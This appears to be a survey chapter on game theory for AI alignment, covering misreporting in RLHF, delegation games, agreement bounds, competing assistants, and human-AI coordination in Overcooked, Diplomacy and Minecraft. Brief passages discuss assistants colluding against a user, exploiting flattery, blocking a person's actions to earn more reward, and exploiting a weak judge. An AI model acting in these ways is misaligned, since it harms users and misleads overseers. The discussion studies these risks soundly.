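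In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that good lies are easy to find for one common method, so the difficulty of finding them does not keep the machine safe in practice. In this method, the machine pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which its own behaviour would match their average. A person who wants the average to equal a target should therefore demonstrate N times the target minus the sum of the others' demonstrations, where N is the number of people. In the example of the shared setting, this gives 3 × 6 − (2 + 5) = 11, and 10 is the closest she can get. The calculation is longer in a grid world with many features, but a computer can still do it quickly.

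Their remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them. A person's total payoff is then

β · (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from what the machine does afterwards).

Here β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to her, not how carefully she chooses. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, she loses at least β and gains at most M by lying, so honesty is her best choice whenever β exceeds M.

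A small election shows that a lower β also helps. Three people vote on three options, and a random draw breaks ties. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she does better to vote for her second choice and get 0.4. If she also receives whatever she votes for, with β = 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a vote for her second choice is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of possible valuations for which a voter can gain by lying falls from one third to one ninth.

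Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating their racist comments within a day. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. This is plausible, but people also behave differently at work for reasons unrelated to what they want from a chatbot.

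Honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best option. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person chooses it if both are perfectly rational. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a machine that watches such people and then commits to one option can keep losing welfare in every later round, which cannot happen with a single person. In this case, ideal agents are harder to serve than error-prone ones, because Boltzmann-rational people would sometimes choose the middle option by mistake and so reveal how much they value it.

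To get more information from rational people, the machine can let each person choose repeatedly and reward her only for options she hasn't chosen before. Because people prefer earlier rewards, they choose in order of preference and reveal their whole ranking. The machine then picks an option at random, favoring higher-ranked ones. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the expected total by a factor that grows roughly as √(M log M), where M is now the number of options. A ranking doesn't show how strong the preferences are, and in the example with two people the machine would pick the compromise only about 30 percent of the time.

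### Raters who misreport

Payments can also make honest reporting each person's best strategy. Suppose one person values option X at 3, and two others value option Y at 2 each. A machine that maximises total reported value chooses Y if everyone is honest. If the first person claims that X is worth 5 to her, she gets X, but the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges her 4, the value the others lose. Her net gain is 3 − 4 = −1, whereas honesty would have given her 0. The mechanism requires people to value outcomes in money, and a payment of 4 may mean much less to a rich person than to a poor one.

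Cai and colleagues list several models of RLHF in which raters misreport to sway the trained model. Haoran Sun and colleagues study a developer who trains one model for several groups, each of which reports its own reward function. If the training is free, the groups usually gain by misreporting, and the researchers designed payments that make honesty a dominant strategy. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan instead adjust each rater's weight over time. In their model this keeps raters honest, and the total loss over T rounds grows only as √T, compared with T if the developer averages the feedback. The method is designed to find the most accurate rater, so it suits factual questions better than matters of taste.

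In 2025 Thomas Kleine Büning and colleagues applied the median to RLHF. They proved that with k raters, a strategy-proof method can do k times worse than the best policy. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes a cautious median of the estimates. It is only approximately strategy-proof, but its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, if the comparisons cover enough of the possible answers.

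### Misreporting when honesty is best

Under these guarantees, honest reporting is in people's interest, but people don't always report honestly. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied admissions to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, which use a strategy-proof matching procedure. Applicants could rank funded and unfunded places in the same programme separately. About a fifth of those who faced this choice ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one out, although the funding came with no conditions. Weaker applicants did this more often.

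Some of these applicants may have thought that asking for less would improve their chances, which is a mistake under this procedure. Others may have wanted to avoid the disappointment of a refusal. Their ranking then does serve their interests, but it still doesn't show that they would rather study without funding.

Laboratory experiments have found similar behaviour in auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that people persistently bid more than that. When the price rose openly and bidders dropped out one by one, they soon learned to stop at what the item was worth to them, even though ideal agents should reach the same result in both auctions.

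Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the point where a person could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Consider someone who values a vase at 10. In the sealed auction, an honest bid of 10 might win nothing, while a bid of 12 might win the vase for 1. To see that the honest bid is still best, she has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids. In the open auction, she only has to notice that staying in at a price of 8 can't hurt her if she leaves at 10, and that staying in at 11 can't help her.

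Li tested this with a procedure in which people take turns receiving a prize. When people submitted ranked lists in advance, more than a third of the games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with fewer than a tenth when people picked from the remaining prizes on their turn.

The median rule is strategy-proof but not obviously so. The person who wants 6 gets 0 after an honest report if the other two report 0, but she could get exactly 6 after reporting 10 if their reports were different. If she reports 4 to seem reasonable, the median can fall from 5 to 4, which leaves her worse off. An assistant that assumes her report is honest because honesty is optimal will also record the wrong preference for her. For real people, a designer may therefore do better with a simple choice than with a rule under which the benefit of honesty is hard to see.

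### When each person sends an agent

In a delegation game, each person acts only through their own AI agent. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 and the coast road 2, but each car loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the coast road.

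| | Second car: motorway | Second car: coast |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: coast** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose these are also the passengers' payoffs, so each car is perfectly aligned with its passenger. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different roads, the passengers' average payoff would have been 4.

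The loss can be much larger. Suppose two people each have an assistant that can either share its information or keep it. If both assistants share, each person gets 100, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, its owner gets 0 and the other person gets 101. Keeping the information is better for an assistant's owner whatever the other assistant does, so two perfectly loyal and competent assistants will both keep it, and each person will get 1 instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a loss can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst conceivable results.

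They measure four properties of a delegation game, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its owner's, after rescaling both so that only the preferences matter. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0. If a passenger values the coast road at 6 and the motorway at 2, with the same congestion penalties, the first car's alignment with her is about 0.16.
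- **Individual capability** is how far an agent gets from its worst possible payoff towards its best, given what the others do. If the other car takes the motorway, a car that tosses a coin gets 2.5 on average, halfway between 2 and 3, so it scores 0.5.
- **Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' preferences are to their common welfare.
- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium, by any means, such as promises or rules. Two cars that always take different roads score 1, and two that always meet on the motorway score 0.

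The main theorem limits how much average welfare the people lose compared with the best possible outcome:

loss ≤ (4K/n)·Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r·[(W₀ − W_ε) + (1 − CC)(W* − W₀)] + R.

The sum over the n people is the loss from misalignment, where IAᵢ is individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the strength of person i's preferences and K is a constant. In the square brackets, W* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, W₀ is their payoff in the worst equilibrium, and W_ε is the worst they could get given their individual errors. CC is collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the people's, and R corrects for agents whose payoffs need different conversion factors. For the two loyal cars, misalignment, errors, R and CC are all 0 and r is 1, so the bound is 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

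The correction R matters because perfect alignment and capability scores don't guarantee the highest total welfare. Suppose option X is worth 3 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and option Y is worth 5 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Y has the higher total. If Ann's agent multiplies her utilities by ten, it still ranks everything as she does, but the agents' total is now 30 for X and 5 for Y, so cooperative agents choose X.

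The theorem also shows that treating agents as nearly ideal can be risky when several of them interact. In a single-agent problem, small errors cause small losses. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games whose equilibria are all ideal, arbitrarily small individual errors can lead to almost the worst possible result. Many games are more robust, and the bound is tighter for them.

In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the people's welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited observations. To estimate capability, an observer must know what the agents could have achieved and see them act both alone and together. All the agents were mathematical, and the model leaves out people who act for themselves or share an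 agent.

### How many messages agreement takes

People and AI systems could try to settle their differences before they act. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a conversation in which the parties exchange estimates until they agree. For example, a trip is worth 1 to Alice if she is free and the flight has seats, and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds half the time. Alice knows whether she is free, and her assistant, Rob, knows whether the flight has seats.

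1. Alice is free, so she estimates the value of the trip at 0.5 and sends this number.
2. Rob infers that she is free, because she would otherwise have sent 0. He knows that there are seats, so he sends 1.
3. Alice infers that there are seats, and both now estimate the value at 1.

In the general model, N people and machines do this for M tasks, each with up to D possible states of the world. They succeed if, for every task, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the players in an assistance game, they may start with different priors.

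In the conference version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that perfectly rational parties with unlimited computing power need at most about

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, up to a constant factor. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior, and the second is the cost of agreeing once they have one. The bound stays the same if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low". D can be enormous, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. If two parties already share a prior, D drops out entirely and the number of messages depends only on ε and δ, as Scott Aaronson showed in 2005.

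There is also a lower bound: for some tasks and priors, every method must exchange at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits. This bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks, M, and the square of the number of parties, N. For a class of methods in which the parties first build a common prior and no message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly, the bound also grows with D times the initial distance between the parties' priors.

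Limited computing power and noisy messages make the guarantee far weaker. Bounded agents have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and the time that Nayebi's method may need grows exponentially with D, M and N. If the agents must also be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners, the upper bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits, even for two agents with one task, a common prior and very loose tolerances. This bound applies to one method and doesn't show that real agents need so long. But a separate result shows that any sampling method needs many samples to find disagreements about rare events. If two parties' beliefs differ only about something with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to find the difference.

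Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and that designers should agree on a small set of values and focus on the situations where safety matters most. The lower bound supports part of this conclusion, because in the worst case each additional value requires more communication, however intelligent the parties are. But an amount of communication proportional to M is prohibitive only if M is enormous. The tasks are also unrelated in the worst case, whereas someone who knows that a friend hates cruelty can predict her views on many questions. The factor N² comes from requiring every pair to agree, which isn't necessary in a group that votes.

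Agreement may not be enough, because the parties can agree on a wrong estimate. The model also assumes that everyone sends honest messages, so it does not cover a person who would misreport to pull the shared setting towards 6.

### Competition among misaligned assistants

If making one assistant fully aligned is too difficult, a user might consult several that are misaligned in different ways. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) asked when this would serve her as well as one aligned assistant. In their model, each provider commits to a rule for how its assistant converses. The user knows these rules, talks to the assistants and then acts. Her payoff and the providers' payoffs depend on her action a and the state of the world y, which she can't see.

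The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions Uᵢ is close to the user's own utility function u:

|Σ wᵢ·Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights wᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and c is any constant. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' utility functions. No individual provider has to be close to the user.

For example, suppose a doctor consults two assistants made by rival drug companies. Each company values the patient's health but also gains 10 if the doctor prescribes its drug. The average of their utilities is the patient's benefit plus 5, whichever drug she prescribes, so ε is 0. Suppose drug 2 is better for the patient by 4, but the doctor is about to prescribe drug 1. If the second company's assistant reveals the evidence and she switches, that company gains 14 and the first loses 6. The average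 change is 4, which equals the patient's gain.

The proof generalises this step. If the truth would help the user by more than 2ε, it must help at least one provider, so the providers can't all hide it in equilibrium. Collina and colleagues conclude that in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least what an aligned assistant would have given her, minus 2ε. This version requires that it make no difference which assistant tells her the truth. That condition holds if an aligned assistant could teach her the best action, but only when all the assistants have the same information. If she instead tests the assistants and then uses only the best one, the same guarantee holds even when an aligned assistant couldn't identify her best action.

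Another version of the result covers a user who makes mistakes. She honestly reports her current estimate for each action, then chooses by quantal response, which here means the Boltzmann rule with a constant λ. If utility ranges from 0 to 1, her random errors reduce her utility by at most log(number of actions)/λ, or about 0.07 for two actions and λ = 10. A higher λ reduces this loss but makes her more sensitive to small differences in what the assistants tell her, which weakens another part of the guarantee.

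This version also requires the user's and the assistants' information to overlap suitably, and its bound is very loose. With two actions, λ = 10 and a 1 percent chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, the bound still allows a loss of about 0.6 after 6 × 10²⁰ rounds, even if ε is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for a conversation of realistic length. It also assumes that the user's errors are random and that she draws the right conclusions from what she hears, so it does not cover an assistant that exploits framing or flattery.

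To test the main assumption, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 rewordings of the same instructions and treated each version as a separate assistant. They compared the assistants' scores with those of a simulated person on 1,000 ethical scenarios and those of real viewers on films. The best weighted average of the assistants' scores had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single assistant on the scenarios and 71 percent less on the films. An unweighted average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single assistant. On opinion polls, weighted averages of language models also matched individual people more closely than any single model did.

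These results support the idea that a group can contain a better approximation than any of its members, but they don't establish the assumption. The experiments measured the average squared error, while the theorem limits the largest error over all actions and states. For the version in which the user picks one assistant, smaller errors on the outcomes the proof compares would be enough. In the ethics test, the simulated person was the same language model as the assistants, with slightly different instructions. In a separate simulation of providers competing to be chosen, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

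The guarantee weakens if the assistants share a flaw. Suppose every provider gains an extra 0.2 from actions that keep the user online. Every weighted average contains this 0.2, and the best choice of c only reduces ε to 0.1. The user can lose 0.2, however many such assistants she consults. Models trained on similar data, or by companies that all earn money from attention, could easily share such flaws.

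Collusion is a different problem, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only changes that one provider would make alone. Suppose a purchase would leave the user worse off by 3. Two providers count her loss as their own, but the first also earns 10 from the sale, while the second, a rival, loses 2. The purchase is therefore worth 7 to the first and −5 to the second. With weights of 1/6 and 5/6, these values average −3, which equals the user's utility, and in equilibrium the rival warns her. But if the first provider pays the rival 6 to stay silent, each provider ends up with 1 and the user loses 3. Two loyal cars need the same ability to make and keep bargains to avoid meeting on the motorway, so agents that cooperate well for their owners may also collude well against a user.

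## Training AI partners for people instead of ideal players

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. But a program that has only played with copies of itself may work badly with a person, because it has learned to rely on a partner who plays as it does.

Assuming an ideal player matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average payoff and an opponent's mistakes can only raise it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the zero-sum game, the program picks a branch where it gets 3 if its opponent replies perfectly and 7 if the opponent errs. In the shared-payoff game, it picks a branch where both players get 8 if the person then makes the right move, but 1, the worst result in the game, if the person errs.

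A partnership can also fail even when nobody makes a mistake. In the household example, the person and the robot did best if she cooked and it cleaned, but the reverse was also an equilibrium. If two copies of the robot practise together and settle on the reverse, the robot will later cook no matter what the person does, and a person who also cooks will get nothing.

Programs that train together have developed strange conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give hints about each other's cards, some used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example, since programs that learn to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

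### An experiment in a shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The five kitchens posed different problems, such as one where the players easily bumped into each other and another where neither could make and deliver a soup alone.

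The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They divided the recordings into two sets and trained a neural network on each to predict a person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. One clone served as a training partner and the other stood in for a person in tests. They compared three agents:

- The self-play agent trained with itself.
- The population agent trained in a group of three, whose worst member was regularly replaced by an altered copy of the best.
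- The human-aware agent trained with the first clone, in most kitchens after some initial self-play.

The first two agents scored very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The human-aware agent did better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself. The stand-in's poor play therefore explains only part of the other agents' low scores.

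Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The human-aware agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Overall, it scored higher than each of them by a statistically significant margin, and in some cases it scored more with a person than two people scored together.

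This analysis left out 41 games in which people didn't cooperate, for example because they kept getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With these games included, the advantage over the population agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agent's failures came from its rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one, so it stood waiting for soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually kept to one direction and collided with people repeatedly until they gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and sometimes adapted to the direction the person chose. The differences between the two agents were smaller with real people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits.

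A human model can also make an agent worse. In tests in two kitchens, a program planned its moves around a prediction of its partner's. It did well with an exact model of the stand-in, but when it used the other clone as its model, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. The loop continued because these planning tests allowed no randomness in either player's moves.

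### Partners with different habits

The clone plays more randomly than a trained agent, so perhaps it helped only by exposing its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training in a population should also have provided variety but helped little. However, a population of three similar agents may not be varied enough.

In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play, which provides more varied training partners without human data. It trains many agents separately by self-play and keeps versions from different stages of training, so that the early ones can stand in for less skilled people. A new agent then learns to work with all these versions.

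All of these partners still try to maximise the same score. *Overcooked* can include tomatoes as well as onions, and a player who dislikes onions may use only tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that an agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this preference and added onions to its partner's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding training partners with preferences that the game's score doesn't reward. This works only if the designer's range of preferences comes close to what real people want.

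*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead looks for different conventions, or ways of cooperating. Each new training partner has to score well with a copy of itself but badly with the earlier partners, so it must learn a new convention. In one kitchen, 25 people tried four agents, and only the agent trained this way scored higher on average than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence that the agent is better than an expert, since it was one of four agents tested in one kitchen.

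The same study analysed 5,000 situations from games with people to see which convention the people were following. In just over half of them, no convention was more than 50 percent likely, so an agent that could only recognise a convention and follow it would often have had little evidence for choosing one.

### Planning anchored to imitation

A program trained only to imitate people predicts their moves fairly well but tends to play worse than they do. For example, a chess program trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999 generally plays below their level, except in very fast games. Strong players look several moves ahead, and a program that only predicts their next move doesn't fully reproduce this.

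Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. Let τ(a) be the probability that an imitation model gives to action a, and Q(a) the action's expected value. The planned policy P maximises

average Q − λ·KL(P ‖ τ).

The KL term is the same kind of penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference policy in a preference game. Here it keeps the plan close to human behaviour, and λ sets how strongly. The solution is

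P(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80 percent of the time, but the second is better, with τ = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0, 1). At λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the program chooses the second action about 40 percent of the time. At λ = 0.25, the second action's weight rises to 0.2 × e⁴ ≈ 10.9 and its probability to about 93 percent. A very large λ leaves the human proportions unchanged, and a λ near zero makes the program choose the better action almost every time.

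If τ gave both actions the same probability, the formula would be the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. Unlike that rule, piKL can represent a person who usually chooses the worse option. The canteen customer's pull towards the default meal could be part of τ. But piKL takes Q as given, so it suits only people whose goals are already known.

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so the program repeatedly recalculates every player's policy and uses the average of those policies. Jacob and colleagues used a closely related form of search for chess and Go. With the best settings, it predicted 54.3 percent of the moves of chess players rated around 1900, compared with 53.2 percent for the imitation model alone. In Go, it predicted 58.5 percent, compared with 57.8 percent. These gains are small, but the search also won more than 85 percent of its games against the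 imitation models. When the search gave too little weight to human play, it predicted people's moves less accurately than imitation alone.

### Diplomacy against people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players move at once, and a player can rarely advance without another's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

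DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play without human data, was better than any person at a two-player zero-sum version of the game. In the seven-player version, it played well with copies of itself but badly with other agents. That version is also zero-sum, but with more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a good result against people who play differently, as Nagel's guessing game showed.

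Bakhtin and colleagues combined self-play with piKL to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. During planning, they gave each player a range of possible λ values, because some people play more carefully than others. In the example with two actions, a population split evenly between λ = 1 and λ = 0.25 would choose the second action about 67 percent of the time. Diplodocus predicts human-like play from others but uses a low λ for its own moves, so it does not copy their mistakes.

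In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. The average score in a seven-player game is about 14 percent.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL, stronger pull | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL, weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
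| BRBot | Best response to an imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers players with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or that the tournament alone distinguishes it from BRBot. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Three expert players who judged the agents blind all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

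If BRBot's weakness is real, it would come from its imitation model of human play. That model blunders more often than people do, so the best response to it relies on mistakes that real opponents don't make.

Cicero, a later agent, also negotiates in ordinary language. According to Meta AI (2022), it predicts what each player will do, then uses piKL to improve these predictions while keeping them close to the originals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. These results show that an agent can model people well enough to cooperate with them when doing so raises its own score, which is different from helping them reach their goals.

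### AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers had solved only assistance games with few possible goals, generally fewer than 20. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The game takes place in a version of *Minecraft*, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid where each location holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person sees the plan of the house to be built. Both the person and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, so each has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them both 1 point. The plans come from houses people built in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of them for testing.

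An assistant can help in some ways while knowing little about a person's plan. If the person outlines a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle. To help with the decorations, it has to know much more about what she wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the person, then looked for the assistant's best response to it. This is easier than finding the best pair of policies, as in the original assistance game, because the simulated person doesn't change her behaviour to suit the assistant. They trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more probable if higher rewards tend to follow them. The assistant could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but when the plan was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing.

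One reason is that the assistant's reward also depends on what the person does, so a good action may be followed by a low reward. A reasonable guess about the plan may also be wrong. At the start of training, most of the assistant's placements and removals are wrong, so the easiest thing to learn is to stop making them. PPO has to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time, using only this noisy reward.

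Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions, along with extra training to place the right blocks, helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training with this reward is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by preventing the person from acting so it can do the work itself.

AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by self-play, and uses a neural network with a memory of the game so far. The network estimates which actions are promising, how valuable the situation is, what the person will do next and which type of block belongs at each location. The program uses these estimates as follows:

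1. It considers an action for the assistant, favouring those that look valuable or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a likely human action from the network's predictions and works out what the grid would then look like.
3. It calculates the expected reward from the predicted plan. If a location has a 70 percent chance of needing a particular block, for example, placing that block there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.
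4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, estimates the value of that situation, and uses the result to update the values of the actions that led there.
5. After many such simulations, it chooses mainly among the actions it examined most often.

Training then adjusts the network to match the search results, the person's actual actions and the true plan, so the program learns something about the plan from every game, even when its own actions were unhelpful.

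Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated person based on imitation:

| | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about a fifth of her actions, and together they completed more of the house. It did equally well when the trained network chose actions without search, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra calculation during the game. A version without memory didn't help, which makes sense because the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person has done so far.

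### Which human model made the best assistant

An AI assistant that works well with one simulated person may not work well with real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained to maximize reward, one with PPO in a form approximating Boltzmann rationality and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player assisted. The remaining three models used piKL to combine this imitation with planning.

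The researchers measured prediction error by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the action the person took. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 percent, and 6.85 to about 0.1 percent. The imitation and piKL rows below are for the versions trained on all the recordings.

| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed alone after 10 minutes | Assistant trained with this kind of model |
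|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | Among the worst |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | Among the worst |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | In between |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | Best overall |
| Real people | – | 80% | – |

The model that predicted people's actions more accurately did not always produce the better assistant. Imitation predicted individual actions slightly better than piKL, and its lead was larger when people had an assistant (1.99 compared with 2.20). But small errors accumulated over a game. After an unusual action, the imitation model faced situations that weren't in the recordings and made more errors, so it built much more slowly than people do. The piKL model built at a pace closer to that of real people, which probably made it a better training partner.

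Accuracy still mattered, as the two models that pursued reward alone were by far the worst at predicting people and also produced the worst assistants. One of the two was approximately Boltzmann-rational, so adding random error was a poor substitute for modeling how people build.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested each assistant with all eight human models, including those it hadn't trained with. In most pairings, the simulated person needed fewer actions than when working alone and completed at least as much of the house. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, with more complete houses and fewer human actions. However, every partner was simulated. Only one of these assistants, which had trained with the piKL model in the table, later worked with people, so another human model might have produced a better assistant for them.

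### The study with real participants

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round alone, they built it under four conditions in random order, which were without help, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a program trained to imitate human assistants. That program first learned to predict how people build and then to copy an expert assistant, much as language models usually go through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning before RLHF.

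Participants needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two extra blocks, it removed the rest.

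The study is encouraging but small. It also compared AssistanceZero with a fairly weak baseline, since the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, far less data than language model developers would have. The study did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would struggle to judge actions one at a time, because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and whether moving left is more helpful than moving up depends on what the assistant does next.

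The participants also had a complete plan in front of them, so the study doesn't test whether the assistant could distinguish a correction from a change of mind.

### From building houses to coaching and conversation

A person may want to become better at a task as well as finish it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach for people learning to fly racing drones in a simulator. The coach blends the learner's command with an expert program's:

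command = w × expert's command + (1 − w) × learner's command.

If the learner steers at 0.2, the expert would steer at 0.6, and w is 0.5, then the drone steers at 0.4. The coach continually adjusts w and can let the learner make mistakes she can learn from.

Wang and colleagues argue that a shared payoff doesn't suit coaching. In their model, the learner wants to fly well now and is happy to rely on help, while the coach's payoff depends on how well the learner would fly alone. But an assistance game could include her future skill in the shared payoff. If she came to learn, she and the coach have the same goal, even when she would like more help at that moment. If she only wants to win today's race, a coach that holds back help overrides her preference.

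The coach trained with simulated learners who followed the Boltzmann rule, with a β that increased with their skill. Their skill could rise after a success or a failure. In a study with 33 people, average lap times fell by 27.9 percent after 40 minutes of this coaching, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent for two other coaching methods.

A crude human model was therefore enough to train a useful coach, although a similar model had produced one of the worst assistants in Minecraft. The drone coach may have succeeded because it already knew the task and had to infer only the learner's skill. Wang and colleagues also varied how quickly the simulated learners improved, which kept the coach from specializing in one kind of learner.

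Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar training method for language models. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions, and a description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would simulate the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the payoff would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions before answering. A coding assistant's goal could be a set of tests for the finished program to pass. If the person couldn't see some of these tests, the assistant would still gain by fixing errors the person hadn't noticed.

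This is an outline for future work. In Minecraft, the program could predict the plan one location at a time and calculate exactly how many points each action would earn. A request for an essay doesn't divide as neatly, and the judge's verdict would replace the exact score. An assistant would gain nothing by fooling only the simulated person, but it could still earn a high reward for bad work if it found a weakness in the judge.

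## Language models as stand-ins for people in games

The training method that Laidlaw and colleagues outline for conversations needs a simulated person who can talk, and a language model is the obvious candidate. Language models have already stood in for people as raters in most of the preference-game experiments and as judges in some of the debates. Economists also use them in place of laboratory subjects because a trial run costs so little.

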